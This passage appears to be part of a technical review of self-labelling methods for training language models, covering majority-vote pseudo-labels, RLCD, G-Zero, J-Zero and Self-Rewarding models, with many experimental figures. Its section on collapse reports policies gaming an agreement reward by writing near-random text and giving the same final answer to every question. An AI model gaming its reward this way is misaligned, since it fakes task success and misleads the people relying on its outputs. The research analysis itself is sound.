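Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. The sample may be unrepresentative, or the policy's most likely answer may itself be wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, of which the policy gives the right one with probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ votes miss the policy's more likely answer is at most

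$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

This falls quickly as $m$ grows. If $\rho$ is 0.7, the vote is right about 90% of the time with nine samples and 99% with 33. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the vote is wrong at those same rates, so more samples make the label more stable whether or not it is correct.

Their remedy, PC-Dr.DPO, makes more cautious updates on problems with divided votes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it addresses only the first cause, since a firm majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. Vote-margin weighting has the same weakness, and gives a weight of 0.75 to a wrong answer shared by seven of eight samples.

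Training then strengthens the majority. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, model a single problem on which each answer's reward is its current probability $p_i$. In the simplest version of their model, the log-odds between two answers change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i-p_j.$$

The more common answer's lead therefore grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. Bonuses that treat all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples, but they don't change which answer is most common. On 500 MATH problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sample.

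Prasad and colleagues' results show an early form of the problem. The winning answer's share of the vote rose with each iteration, but the accuracy of an eight-sample vote on GSM8K fell from 71.5% after the first iteration to 71.1% after the second and 70.8% after the third. The accuracy of single answers still improved, though by only 0.3 points in the third iteration. *SeRL* (2025), a later method that also votes on self-written problems, explicitly aims to train a model to reach its many-sample accuracy with one response.

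### Collapse in longer runs

The clearest failures come from reinforcement learning, where each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 samples per problem. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on known answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

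That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the policy correctly computes a sum as 142 and then puts 0 in the answer box. In the paper's runs, the share of majority labels that were correct rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

The timing of the collapse depends on the model and the problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable on MATH, but the general Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse on science questions after a sudden rise in reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward it tested that came from the model's own outputs. How soon the fall came depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy.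 Models trained on small sets of problems did not collapse, even when the majority answer to every problem was wrong at the start.

These runs show that optimising agreement over a longer period can lead to collapse. Prasad and colleagues stopped after two or three iterations and discarded problems without a clear winner, so their method may not collapse in the same way.

### Wrong votes that cancel out

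A wrong label matters less than the single-problem model suggests, because each update combines many problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates that majority votes and known answers would produce from the same responses. After correcting for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction in all five models they tested. A problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

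The effect of the errors depended on whether they had something in common. Flipping about 20% of the correct labels at random didn't change the direction of the expected update. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced its cosine with the correct update to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

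Training on votes for other problems could even correct a wrong majority. Qwen3-4B-Base began with a wrong majority on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of this training, the majority was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Across all 500 test problems, training on vote labels raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on known answers raised it to 84.5%.

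These results are compatible with collapse. Scattered mistakes on different problems largely cancel, but a habit of giving the same answer to every question affects all the problems, so it does not cancel. Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, and over the nine steps they examined most closely, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than expected by chance.

### Co-rewarding and other repairs

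The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the best checkpoint.

*Co-rewarding* instead takes the votes from a source other than the responses being trained. In its first version, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The majority answer to the rephrased question labels the responses to the original, and vice versa. In the second version, the votes come from a teacher model whose weights are a slowly changing average of the policy's past weights. Each update averages the teacher's old weights with the current policy's, giving the old weights at least 99% of the total, so a sudden change in the policy's answers barely affects the labels. The third version combines the two. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 MATH problems after training on about 14,000 DAPO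 problems.

| Labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary majority vote | 78.6 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
| Slow teacher | 80.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| Both | 81.6 | 79.2 | 48.6 |
| Known answers | 86.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |

The slow teacher is the better-supported fix. It stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO, whereas the version with rephrased questions still collapsed on DAPO. Even on MATH, much of the benefit of rephrasing may have come from having more training questions. Qwen3-8B reached 93.5% on GSM8K with ordinary voting on the original and rephrased questions together, compared with 93.7% when the labels for each set came from the other.

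The teacher has to keep learning. When it is frozen, the 8B model's score in the table falls from 80.6% to 78.0%, and label accuracy hardly improves during training. Zhang and colleagues also report that training with the slow teacher's labels gave a higher score on GSM8K than training with known answers (94.0% against 87.2%). However, the starting model scored 72.4% on the harder MATH problems and only 27.8% on GSM8K, so much of the GSM8K gain may have come from learning the expected answer format.

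Other fixes monitor the votes. TTRL-Guard, from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often the lead changes. If the lead on a problem has been changing and then stops, a wrong answer may be taking over, so the method intervenes. CREAM, a self-rewarding method, instead checks for agreement between successive checkpoints.

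*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such safeguards still base the reward on the model's own answers. A false belief can persist despite both a rephrased question and a slow teacher, and it can also mislead a policy that judges its own outputs. Outside evidence could remove this dependence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives verified solutions more weight in the vote. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

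### Text without a final answer

Voting needs a way to extract an answer from each sample and a rule for deciding when two answers match. Eight different poems written for the same prompt would form eight groups with one vote each, so every margin would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) adapts the vote to long responses by checking how far individual facts agree across several samples. It then builds pairs from the responses with high and low agreement. On two tests of factual accuracy, this method beat a supervised one by an average of 1.95 points. But agreement on facts is weak evidence that a response is clear, well organised or suited to the reader, and a vote on style would favour the style the policy already uses most often.

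For tasks such as summarisation, Prasad and colleagues suggest universal self-consistency, in which a model reads all the responses and picks the most consistent one. That would again depend on the model's ability to judge.

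## RLCD and J-Zero: labels fixed by how the responses were made

When a majority vote over samples isn't possible and the model is a poor judge, a developer can generate the two responses in different ways, one of which should give a better result, and label the response from that method as preferred. No person or model then has to read the responses to label them. Geng and colleagues generated one response with a larger model and the other with a smaller one. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) needs only one model, which it prompts in two opposite ways.

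### One request, two prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) began with conversations that stop where the assistant should reply. They made two versions of each by adding a short description to the final "Assistant" label, for example "harmless, helpful response" in one and "harmful, unhelpful response" in the other. The model answered both, and they used its answer to the harmless, helpful version as the chosen response.

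RLCD uses 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, drawing one at random each time, and a single pair for helpfulness. To sharpen the contrast, it gives the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description, so that a reply labelled helpful follows turns labelled unhelpful. RLCD recommends wording the two prompts as similarly as possible, because unintended differences between them can produce unwanted differences between the responses.

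The pairs train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning. In that last stage the policy answers ordinary prompts again.

In one of the paper's examples of what RLCD is meant to fix, a user who wants to ruin someone's reputation asks for help with a damaging accusation. For RLAIF, LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, wrote two replies to the same prompt. One suggested making the accusation in a tweet, and the other suggested a vaguer accusation. Both replies are bad, but LLaMA-7B gave the first a 0.42 probability of being better and the second 0.58. This preference was stronger than in about 60% of the RLAIF pairs. With RLCD's two prompts, the same model wrote one reply that called the accusation a bad idea and another that encouraged it.

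### How often the labels were right

Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with RLAIF, using the same LLaMA model to write the responses for both methods and to label them for RLAIF. They ran the comparison with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B but always trained LLaMA-7B as the policy, so only the 7B version builds pairs from the policy's own samples.

They measured the labels in two ways. They checked the labels on the pairs with a separate reward model trained on human comparisons. They also used 2,000 human comparisons to test the reward model that each method produced. The table gives both results in percent.

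| Task and model | RLAIF labels correct | RLCD labels correct | RLAIF reward model's agreement with people | RLCD reward model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44 | 54 | 35.6 | 52.4 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46 | 60 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56 | 68 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66 | 74 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

RLCD did better in every row, but its labels were still very noisy. By this measure, 46% of the 7B harmlessness pairs were in the wrong order. The reference model makes mistakes too, so the true figure may be lower. But doubtful pairs are easy to find among the paper's randomly chosen examples. In one, a user asks how to vandalise a mailbox. Under the prompt for a harmless reply, LLaMA-30B wrote that it could help in lots of ways, though it couldn't give specific advice. Under the prompt for a harmful reply, it rebuked the user for not knowing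 right from wrong.

The RLAIF figure of 35.6% is more surprising because random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward model tended to prefer the wrong response. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is less harmful may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. The judging principles also included helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

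Adding example judgements to the prompt raised RLAIF's agreement with people to 40.6% at 7B and 57.0% at 30B, the latter slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the 30B labels as less harmful than RLCD's but also less helpful. The RLAIF policy answered many different requests with nearly the same apology and an offer to ask questions.

On helpfulness at 30B, RLCD's labels were 8 points more accurate, but its reward model was only 0.5 points better. Perhaps the contrasting pairs were easier to judge than the human comparisons, so the reward model learned little about comparing responses of similar quality.

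People also compared the final RLCD and RLAIF policies on 200 prompts per task, dividing nine points between the two each time. With pairs from the 7B model, RLCD scored 5.62 to RLAIF's 3.38 for harmlessness, 5.88 to 3.12 for helpfulness and 5.97 to 3.03 for writing story outlines. With pairs from the 30B model, its lead shrank to 4.71 against 4.29 for harmlessness, 4.51 against 4.49 for helpfulness and 4.76 against 4.24 for outlines.

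Length may account for some of the 7B result. On helpfulness prompts, replies averaged 118 tokens from the RLCD policy, 35 from the RLAIF policy, and 79 from the starting model. At 30B, the averages were much closer, at 108 for RLCD and 85 for RLAIF, and so were the ratings.

### The rescoring test

RLCD differs from RLAIF in both its responses and its labels, so these results don't show which difference helped. To separate them, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's responses, had the LLaMA model relabel them with RLAIF's judging prompts, and trained a new policy on the relabelled pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD policy to each alternative, in percent.

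| Task and model | Against ordinary RLAIF | Against RLCD pairs relabelled by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 85.4 | 86.3 |
| Outlines, 7B | 78.5 | 88.8 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 60.3 | 54.6 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| Outlines, 30B | 35.9 | 36.4 |

At 7B, RLCD beat the relabelled version at least as clearly as it beat RLAIF, so contrasting responses apparently helped little once LLaMA-7B had to label them. This is good evidence that the model followed instructions to write a better or worse reply more reliably than it judged which reply was better.

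RLCD's advantage over RLAIF probably doesn't come from its hard labels, or simply from drawing half its responses from a better prompt. When RLAIF used hard labels too, instead of its usual soft ones, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 71–88% of comparisons at 7B. When RLAIF drew both of its samples from the positive prompt, RLCD still won 81–90% of the time.

At 30B, relabelling was about as good as keeping the original labels, and better for outlines, but only GPT-4 judged this test. When comparing RLCD with RLAIF on outlines at 30B, people slightly preferred RLCD while GPT-4 clearly preferred RLAIF, and the two agreed on only 59% of the examples. The 30B results therefore support a tie more than a win for either kind of label.

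Labels from a capable judge model can be better than labels based on which of two prompts produced each response. In Pace and colleagues' summarization tests, a reward model trained on PaLM 2's labels was clearly more accurate than one trained on RLCD pairs.

### How strong the contrast has to be

Yang and colleagues analyse RLCD under the same assumptions as the normal-distribution example for West-of-N, in which a judge orders two ordinary samples correctly 75% of the time. If the positive prompt's responses are better than the negative prompt's by $g$ standard deviations on average, RLCD's label is correct with probability $\Phi(g/\sqrt2)$. This exceeds the judge's 75% when $g$ is above 0.95.

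The advantage can extend to close pairs. If the two responses differ in true quality by $d$, the chances of a correct label are

$$\text{judge: } \Phi(d/\sqrt2), \qquad \text{RLCD: } \sigma(g\,d).$$

The second formula compares how often the better response comes from the positive prompt with how often it comes from the negative one. In the paper's simulation, with $g=3$ and pairs that differ by at most 0.2, RLCD labels 57.4% of pairs correctly and the judge 52.8%. Neither rate is high, but when two responses look equally good, the prompts that produced them are still some evidence of which is better.

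The real prompts produced gaps far below 3. RLCD's label accuracies in the first table range from 54% to 74%, which in this model implies a $g$ between 0.14 and 0.91. Errors in the reference model could make these estimates too low, but by this measure RLCD won mainly because LLaMA was such a poor judge, labeling only 44–66% of pairs correctly rather than 75%. Current models judge far better than the LLaMA models of 2023, so the large advantage at 7B is weak evidence of how RLCD would compare with self-judging today.

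A stronger contrast between the prompts would make the labels more accurate, but it would also make the pairs easier to tell apart, so the model would learn less from each one. Yang and colleagues suggest weaker prompts for larger models, because these models can produce clearly different responses from a smaller hint.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, used a close relative of RLCD. Their method asks the policy for an answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and for one that deserves a lower score, and marks the first as chosen. They weakened the contrast during training by raising the lower score from 3 in the first iteration to 5 in the second and 7 in the third (one passage gives 9). They started from a Mistral-7B model they had already tuned on UltraFeedback. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.5% to 25.9% over three iterations, compared with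 23.7% when the lower score stayed at 3. When Mistral-7B scored its own responses instead, it gave about 80% of them a 4 out of 5, which left few clear pairs.

### What else the prompts change

The drawback of these labels is that neither response comes from the prompt a user would send. A reply written under an instruction to be harmful may be one the policy would almost never write otherwise. This matters less in RLCD than it would with DPO, because RLCD trains only the reward model on the prompted responses and trains the policy on ordinary ones.

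The two prompts can also produce differences unrelated to quality. In early trials by Yang and colleagues, asking for politeness led the policy to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. The researchers therefore removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts. When the prompts asked only for harmlessness, the trained policy often gave replies irrelevant to the conversation.

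A judge that reads the responses can at least detect that a polite opening adds nothing. A label taken from the prompt rewards whatever the positive prompt tends to produce in every pair. *DCRM* (2025) shows that DPO readily picks up such differences. After training on pairs with a Gemma model's answers as chosen and a Mistral model's as rejected, a Llama-2 chat model used more emojis and other stylistic symbols. In another experiment, the chosen responses were written by humans and the rejected ones by the model itself, and the two sets differed in how many digits they contained. The trained model tended to repeat sentences containing nonsensical calculations.

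Prompt wording can also leak into the responses. Xu and colleagues found replies described in their own text as a "10-score answer" and used a text filter to remove them before training.

Even so, a prompted response can be closer to the policy's usual writing than a human-written one. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe training a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili to refuse unsafe requests. They first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the model's ordinary answers as the rejected ones. The model assigned the human text a low probability, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. They then used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to make the model write its own refusals. According to the report, pairs with these refusals avoided both problems,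 though it gives no figures for the comparison. Only the chosen response needs a special prompt here, so the rejected one stays fully on-policy.

### Scoring a pair with the same two prompts

RLCD gives every pair the same trust, however badly the model followed its instructions. Liu and colleagues, whose method DLMA also samples from contrasting prompts, added a check that requires no written judgement. They measured how probable each response was under both prompts. If $y_+$ came from the positive prompt $p_+$ and $y_-$ from the negative prompt $p_-$, the score is

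$$R=\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_+\mid p_-,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_-\mid p_-,x)}.$$

A high score means that $y_+$ fits the positive prompt much better than the negative one, while $y_-$ does not. If the instructions had no effect on the policy's responses, both ratios are near 1 and the score is near zero.

On 1,000 such pairs labelled by people, Llama-2-7B's labels matched the human ones 56.8% of the time when it judged in text and 79.4% when they were taken from the sign of $R$. For the 13B version, the figures were 60.6% and 80.4%. Even Llama-2-70B matched only 66.2% of the human labels when it judged in text.

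Part of this accuracy comes from RLCD's own labels. A text sampled from one prompt has, on average, a higher log-probability under that prompt than under another, so $R$ is positive on average and mostly repeats RLCD's label. But the size of the score adds information. GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's response in 35% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with a score between 0 and 10, and in 80% of those with a score above 30. The score also tracked GPT-4's preferences when both responses came from the same ordinary prompt. But on an existing dataset of other models' responses, it was hardly better than chance, at 51.0% for the 7B model.

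Liu and colleagues put the score into the DPO loss as a margin that the pair has to reach:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m-0.2\,R\big),$$

with $R$ limited to the range from −40 to 40. At the start of training, when $m$ is 0, a pair with a score of 10 has a weight of 0.88 and one with a score of −10 has a weight of 0.12. Ordinary DPO would give both 0.5. The label never flips, but a doubtful pair has less influence.

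When GPT-4 compared responses from the 7B models, the full method won 30% of comparisons and lost 17% against a version without the score, with the rest tied. Against a version that sampled both responses from the ordinary prompt, it won 53% and lost 24%. The contrast between prompts therefore seems to have contributed more than the scoring. The full method also beat RLCD, 43% to 25%, but it used DPO while RLCD used a reward model and reinforcement learning, which could account for some of the difference.

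### G-Zero: an answer with a hint over one without

The contrast can also come from giving the model a hint for only one of the two responses. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has one model, the Proposer, write a request and a short hint for answering it. The policy answers once with the hint and once without. The hinted answer is the chosen response, and DPO then trains the policy to write such answers without the hint.

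To find useful hints, they measure how much a hint lowers the probability of the unhinted answer $y_r$, averaged over its tokens:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{|y_r|}\big[\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x,h)\big].$$

This is the second half of Liu and colleagues' score, with the hint $h$ as the positive prompt and no hint as the negative one. Reinforcement learning trains the Proposer to make $\delta$ large, with penalties for long hints and repeated requests.

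Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the largest $\delta$, the opposite of Liu and colleagues' choice. They argue that a hint with a very large effect may give away the answer, and that DPO becomes unstable when the chosen response is too far from what the policy would write. They also drop pairs in which the hinted answer copies the request or is more than 2.5 times as long as the other answer.

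The filter made little difference. After one round on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average of seven benchmark scores was 34.96 with the lower half, 34.65 with all pairs and 34.04 with the upper half. The starting model scored 33.95.

A more serious problem is that $\delta$ measures change, not improvement. A misleading hint can make the original answer as improbable as a good hint does. If $\delta$ is close to zero, the hint has barely changed anything, so the label is nearly random. The paper's theoretical guarantee requires that hinted answers are usually better than the originals.

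The benchmark gains are some evidence that they are, but the gains are small and uneven. After two rounds, the average rose to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark closest to the open-ended requests the method is meant for, Llama's score rose from 24.12% to 27.86% and Qwen's fell from 8.94% to 8.47%.

### J-Zero: pairs ordered by role and by method

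*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same principle to keep a reward model useful while the policy improves. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes tasks, and another copy, the Solver, answers them. A reward model called the Judge scores the answers.

Each iteration has three stages:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the Challenger to write tasks on which the Solver's answers get low scores.
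2. The Solver then trains to get high scores, on the tasks where the scores of its answers vary most.
3. The reward model learns from new preference pairs, in eight updates of 64 pairs each.

If the reward model labelled those pairs itself, training could strengthen its biases. Chu and colleagues therefore use two kinds of pair in which the preferred response doesn't depend on the model's scores.

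In a role pair, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer is the chosen one. Training has rewarded the Solver for good answers and the Challenger only for hard tasks, so the Solver should answer better.

To make a decomposition pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five simpler parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer is the chosen response, and the rejected response is one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt. These pairs are meant to give the reward model examples of answers better than the Solver can yet write directly, whereas role pairs contrast the Solver with something weaker.

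### Checking J-Zero's labels

Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the responses in both orders at every iteration of a run with Qwen3-4B-Base. They dropped ties. The prompt required Claude to pick a winner every time, so the ties were presumably the pairs on which its choice changed with the order.

Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role labels in the first iteration, but agreement later fell to about 66%. According to the paper, the tasks became so hard that neither model answered them well, which narrowed the gap between the two models.

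By contrast, Claude agreed with only 21.1% of the decomposition labels in the first iteration and with fewer than half in each of the first three. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth and later reached roughly 70–80%. Splitting up a task doesn't help if the Solver gets the parts wrong. The combined answers may also have contained leftover headings such as "Subtask 1:", which Claude had instructions to penalise heavily.

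Training used equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, so about 54% of the labels in the first iteration agreed with Claude's verdicts (the average of 87.9% and 21.1%), and about 70% did in later iterations. The way a response was made did not guarantee a correct label at any stage, and for early decomposition pairs the opposite label would have been much more accurate. RLCD carries the same risk if the model is too weak to follow the prompts, so it is worth checking a sample of pairs before relying on a labeling rule.

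### What training the reward model added

The next table compares versions of J-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. The verifiable tasks cover mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following, and the open-ended ones include creative writing.

| Version | Verifiable | Open-ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.91 | 9.58 | 27.25 |
| Frozen reward model | 52.72 | 16.37 | 34.54 |
| Role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 | 35.95 |
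| Decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 | 36.62 |
| Both kinds of pair | 54.38 | 20.81 | 37.59 |

Both kinds of pairs helped, and decomposition pairs helped slightly more despite their poor start. With the reward model frozen, the Solver kept up with the full version for three iterations and then stopped improving, while the full version improved through the tenth. Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen model could distinguish. The two versions also diverged at about the time most decomposition labels became correct, which is consistent with that explanation.

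But about 70% of the total gain was achieved with a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf 8B model already trained on preference data. The paper's title says self-improvement "from Zero Data", which is true of the tasks but not of the judgements. None of the experiments shows whether a good reward model could be trained from scratch on role and decomposition pairs.

With a 3B reward model from the same family, training raised the average from 35.82 to 37.48. The gain was about half as large as with the 8B model, but the final average was almost the same.

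The pairs don't seem to have taught the reward model a crude preference for one style. If anything, it came to favor elaborate responses less. On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over the run. The improvement came from hard pairs, where the better response is the plainer one. Accuracy on those rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while accuracy on easy pairs, where the better response is the more elaborate one, fell from 97.40% to 96.66%.

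J-Zero also did much better than G-Zero in the paper's own comparison. On open-ended tasks, J-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 13.23 to 23.41, while G-Zero raised it to 15.31. The comparison is uneven because G-Zero has no outside reward model to learn from. For every method, Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, which may inflate the results a little.

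The gains were far smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. J-Zero raised the model's average from 30.55 to 31.67, and G-Zero lowered it to 30.07.

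## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the policy scores all its own samples

West-of-N and J-Zero both start from a reward model trained on outside preference data. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) drops the separate reward model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, scores them all itself and trains on the highest- and lowest-scored responses.

### One iteration

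The policy first has to learn to judge responses. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a base model from 2023, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of judging, based on responses that people had ranked. The dataset has rankings but no written judgements, so a version of the model trained only on the human-written answers wrote justifications and scores. The researchers kept those whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

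Each iteration then has six steps:

1. A fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes a new prompt after seeing eight examples.
2. The policy samples four responses to it.
3. The policy scores each response out of five, writing a short justification first. The judging prompt adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The policy scores every response three times, and the average becomes its final score.
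5. The highest-scored response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scored the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the method drops the prompt.
6. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the updated policy starts the next iteration.

The policy is the only labeller, but Yuan and colleagues also took prompts from another model and used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

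### Results for Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues call the fine-tuned model "Iteration 1", so their three iterations contain only two rounds of self-labelling. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | New training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | Human answers and judging examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
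| $M_2$ | 3,964 pairs labelled by $M_1$ | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| $M_3$ | 6,942 pairs labelled by $M_2$ | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

In early 2024 this was a strong result for so little human data. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had tuned on far more human annotations, scored 13.87%. The rejected responses seem to matter too. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate 11,254 responses that it had given a perfect 5, it did no better than the model fine-tuned on human answers alone.

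The gains in mathematics were weak. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses out of 10, the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the average for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K's word problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues blame the example prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks. The rubric may also contribute, since none of its five points explicitly requires the answer to be correct.

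### How much of the gain is length

The win rate doubled while responses became 2.3 times as long, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer responses higher. The 20.44% is not corrected for length, because the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2 appeared in April 2024, three months after the paper. The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order, though people can favour longer responses too.

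*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) later repeated the self-rewarding loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a rule that favours shorter responses when the scores are close. It tested several strengths of this rule in the last iteration. With the rule off, responses averaged 2,063 characters and won 36.1% of raw comparisons. With a strong version, they averaged 1,806 characters and won 32.0%. After length correction, the shorter responses did better, winning 35.8% against 34.7% for the longer ones.

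In that case, 257 extra characters added about four points to the raw win rate. $M_3$'s responses are 1,460 characters longer than $M_1$'s, and its win rate is 10.5 points higher. The effect of length probably shrinks as responses grow, and the models differ, but length could plausibly explain much of the gain.

Length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The Llama-3 experiment ran two more rounds of self-labelling than Yuan and colleagues did, with a mild version of the length rule. The length-corrected win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, while mean length barely changed, from 1,943 to 2,005 characters. A policy can therefore improve by training on its own scores without simply writing more.

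### What the judge's accuracy depends on

The model fine-tuned only on human answers agreed with 65.1% of the human rankings. Training on 1,630 judging examples based on human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-labelling added 3.0 more.

The 3.0-point gain is also uncertain. The test covers about 190 prompts averaging 2.85 responses each, or roughly 500 pairs, which gives each figure a standard error of nearly two points. $M_3$ did better than $M_1$ on all five of the paper's judging measures, but these all use the same responses, so they offer only modest support for the claim that a policy becomes a better judge as it becomes a better writer. Also, people wrote the test responses, which probably differ from one another more than four samples from one policy do.

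The wording of the judging prompt had a much larger effect. Yuan and colleagues first tried a prompt from earlier work that also asked for a score out of five, but had the model pick one of five described grades instead of adding up points. The same model agreed with the human rankings on 26.6% of pairs with this prompt, compared with 65.1% with the additive one.

They suggest that the model could not break the single choice down into smaller questions. That would explain poor accuracy, but not accuracy so far below 50%. Ties may count as errors in this figure, but the scores also had a rank correlation of −0.18 with the human order, so the prompt partly reversed the ranking. A policy trained on such labels would learn to prefer the worse response more often than not. Its own scores would not reveal the problem, because they would rise during training. Yuan and colleagues found the problem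 only because they had kept some human rankings for testing, and this check takes little compute compared with a training run.

### Ties and noisy extremes

A five-point scale makes it hard to distinguish four samples from one policy, especially if nearly all of them deserve a 4. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, the scores usually converged to 4, and some judgements didn't follow the required format. The two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 pairs from the same number of prompts.

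Averaging several scorings breaks many of the ties. Suppose the judge gives an ordinary response a 4 in 80% of scorings, a 3 in 10% and a 5 in 10%, and gives a better response a 4 in 70% and a 5 in 30%. The table shows what happens when it scores one response of each kind.

| Outcome | One scoring each | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Better response scores higher | 34% | 63% |
| Tie | 59% | 28% |
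| Ordinary response scores higher | 7% | 9% |

Excluding ties, the label is right 83% of the time with one scoring and 88% with the average of three. Averaging also more than halves the number of lost pairs.

Suppose instead that all four samples are ordinary. If the model scores each sample once, all four scores tie 41% of the time, and the method correctly drops the prompt. If it averages three scorings per sample, all four tie only 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the method keeps a pair whose order is pure chance. Typical averages might be 4, 4.33, 4 and 3.67, where one stray 5 produced the chosen response and one stray 3 produced the rejected one. Dropping exact ties is therefore a weak filter when the scores are averages. Requiring a minimum gap, as 01.AI did for Yi-Lightning, would remove more of these pairs.

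### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgements

Yuan and colleagues' loop uses DPO to train the policy only on responses, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also trains the model to judge. The same model writes responses, scores them and then compares its own judgements.

The policy writes seven responses per prompt and scores each one 11 times. The method then builds a pair from a top tier and a bottom tier of responses, rather than strictly from the highest- and lowest-scored ones. If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and the tier setting is 0.4, responses scoring 4.4 or higher count as equally good, and those scoring 4.2 or lower count as equally bad. The shortest response in the top tier is the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier is the rejected one.

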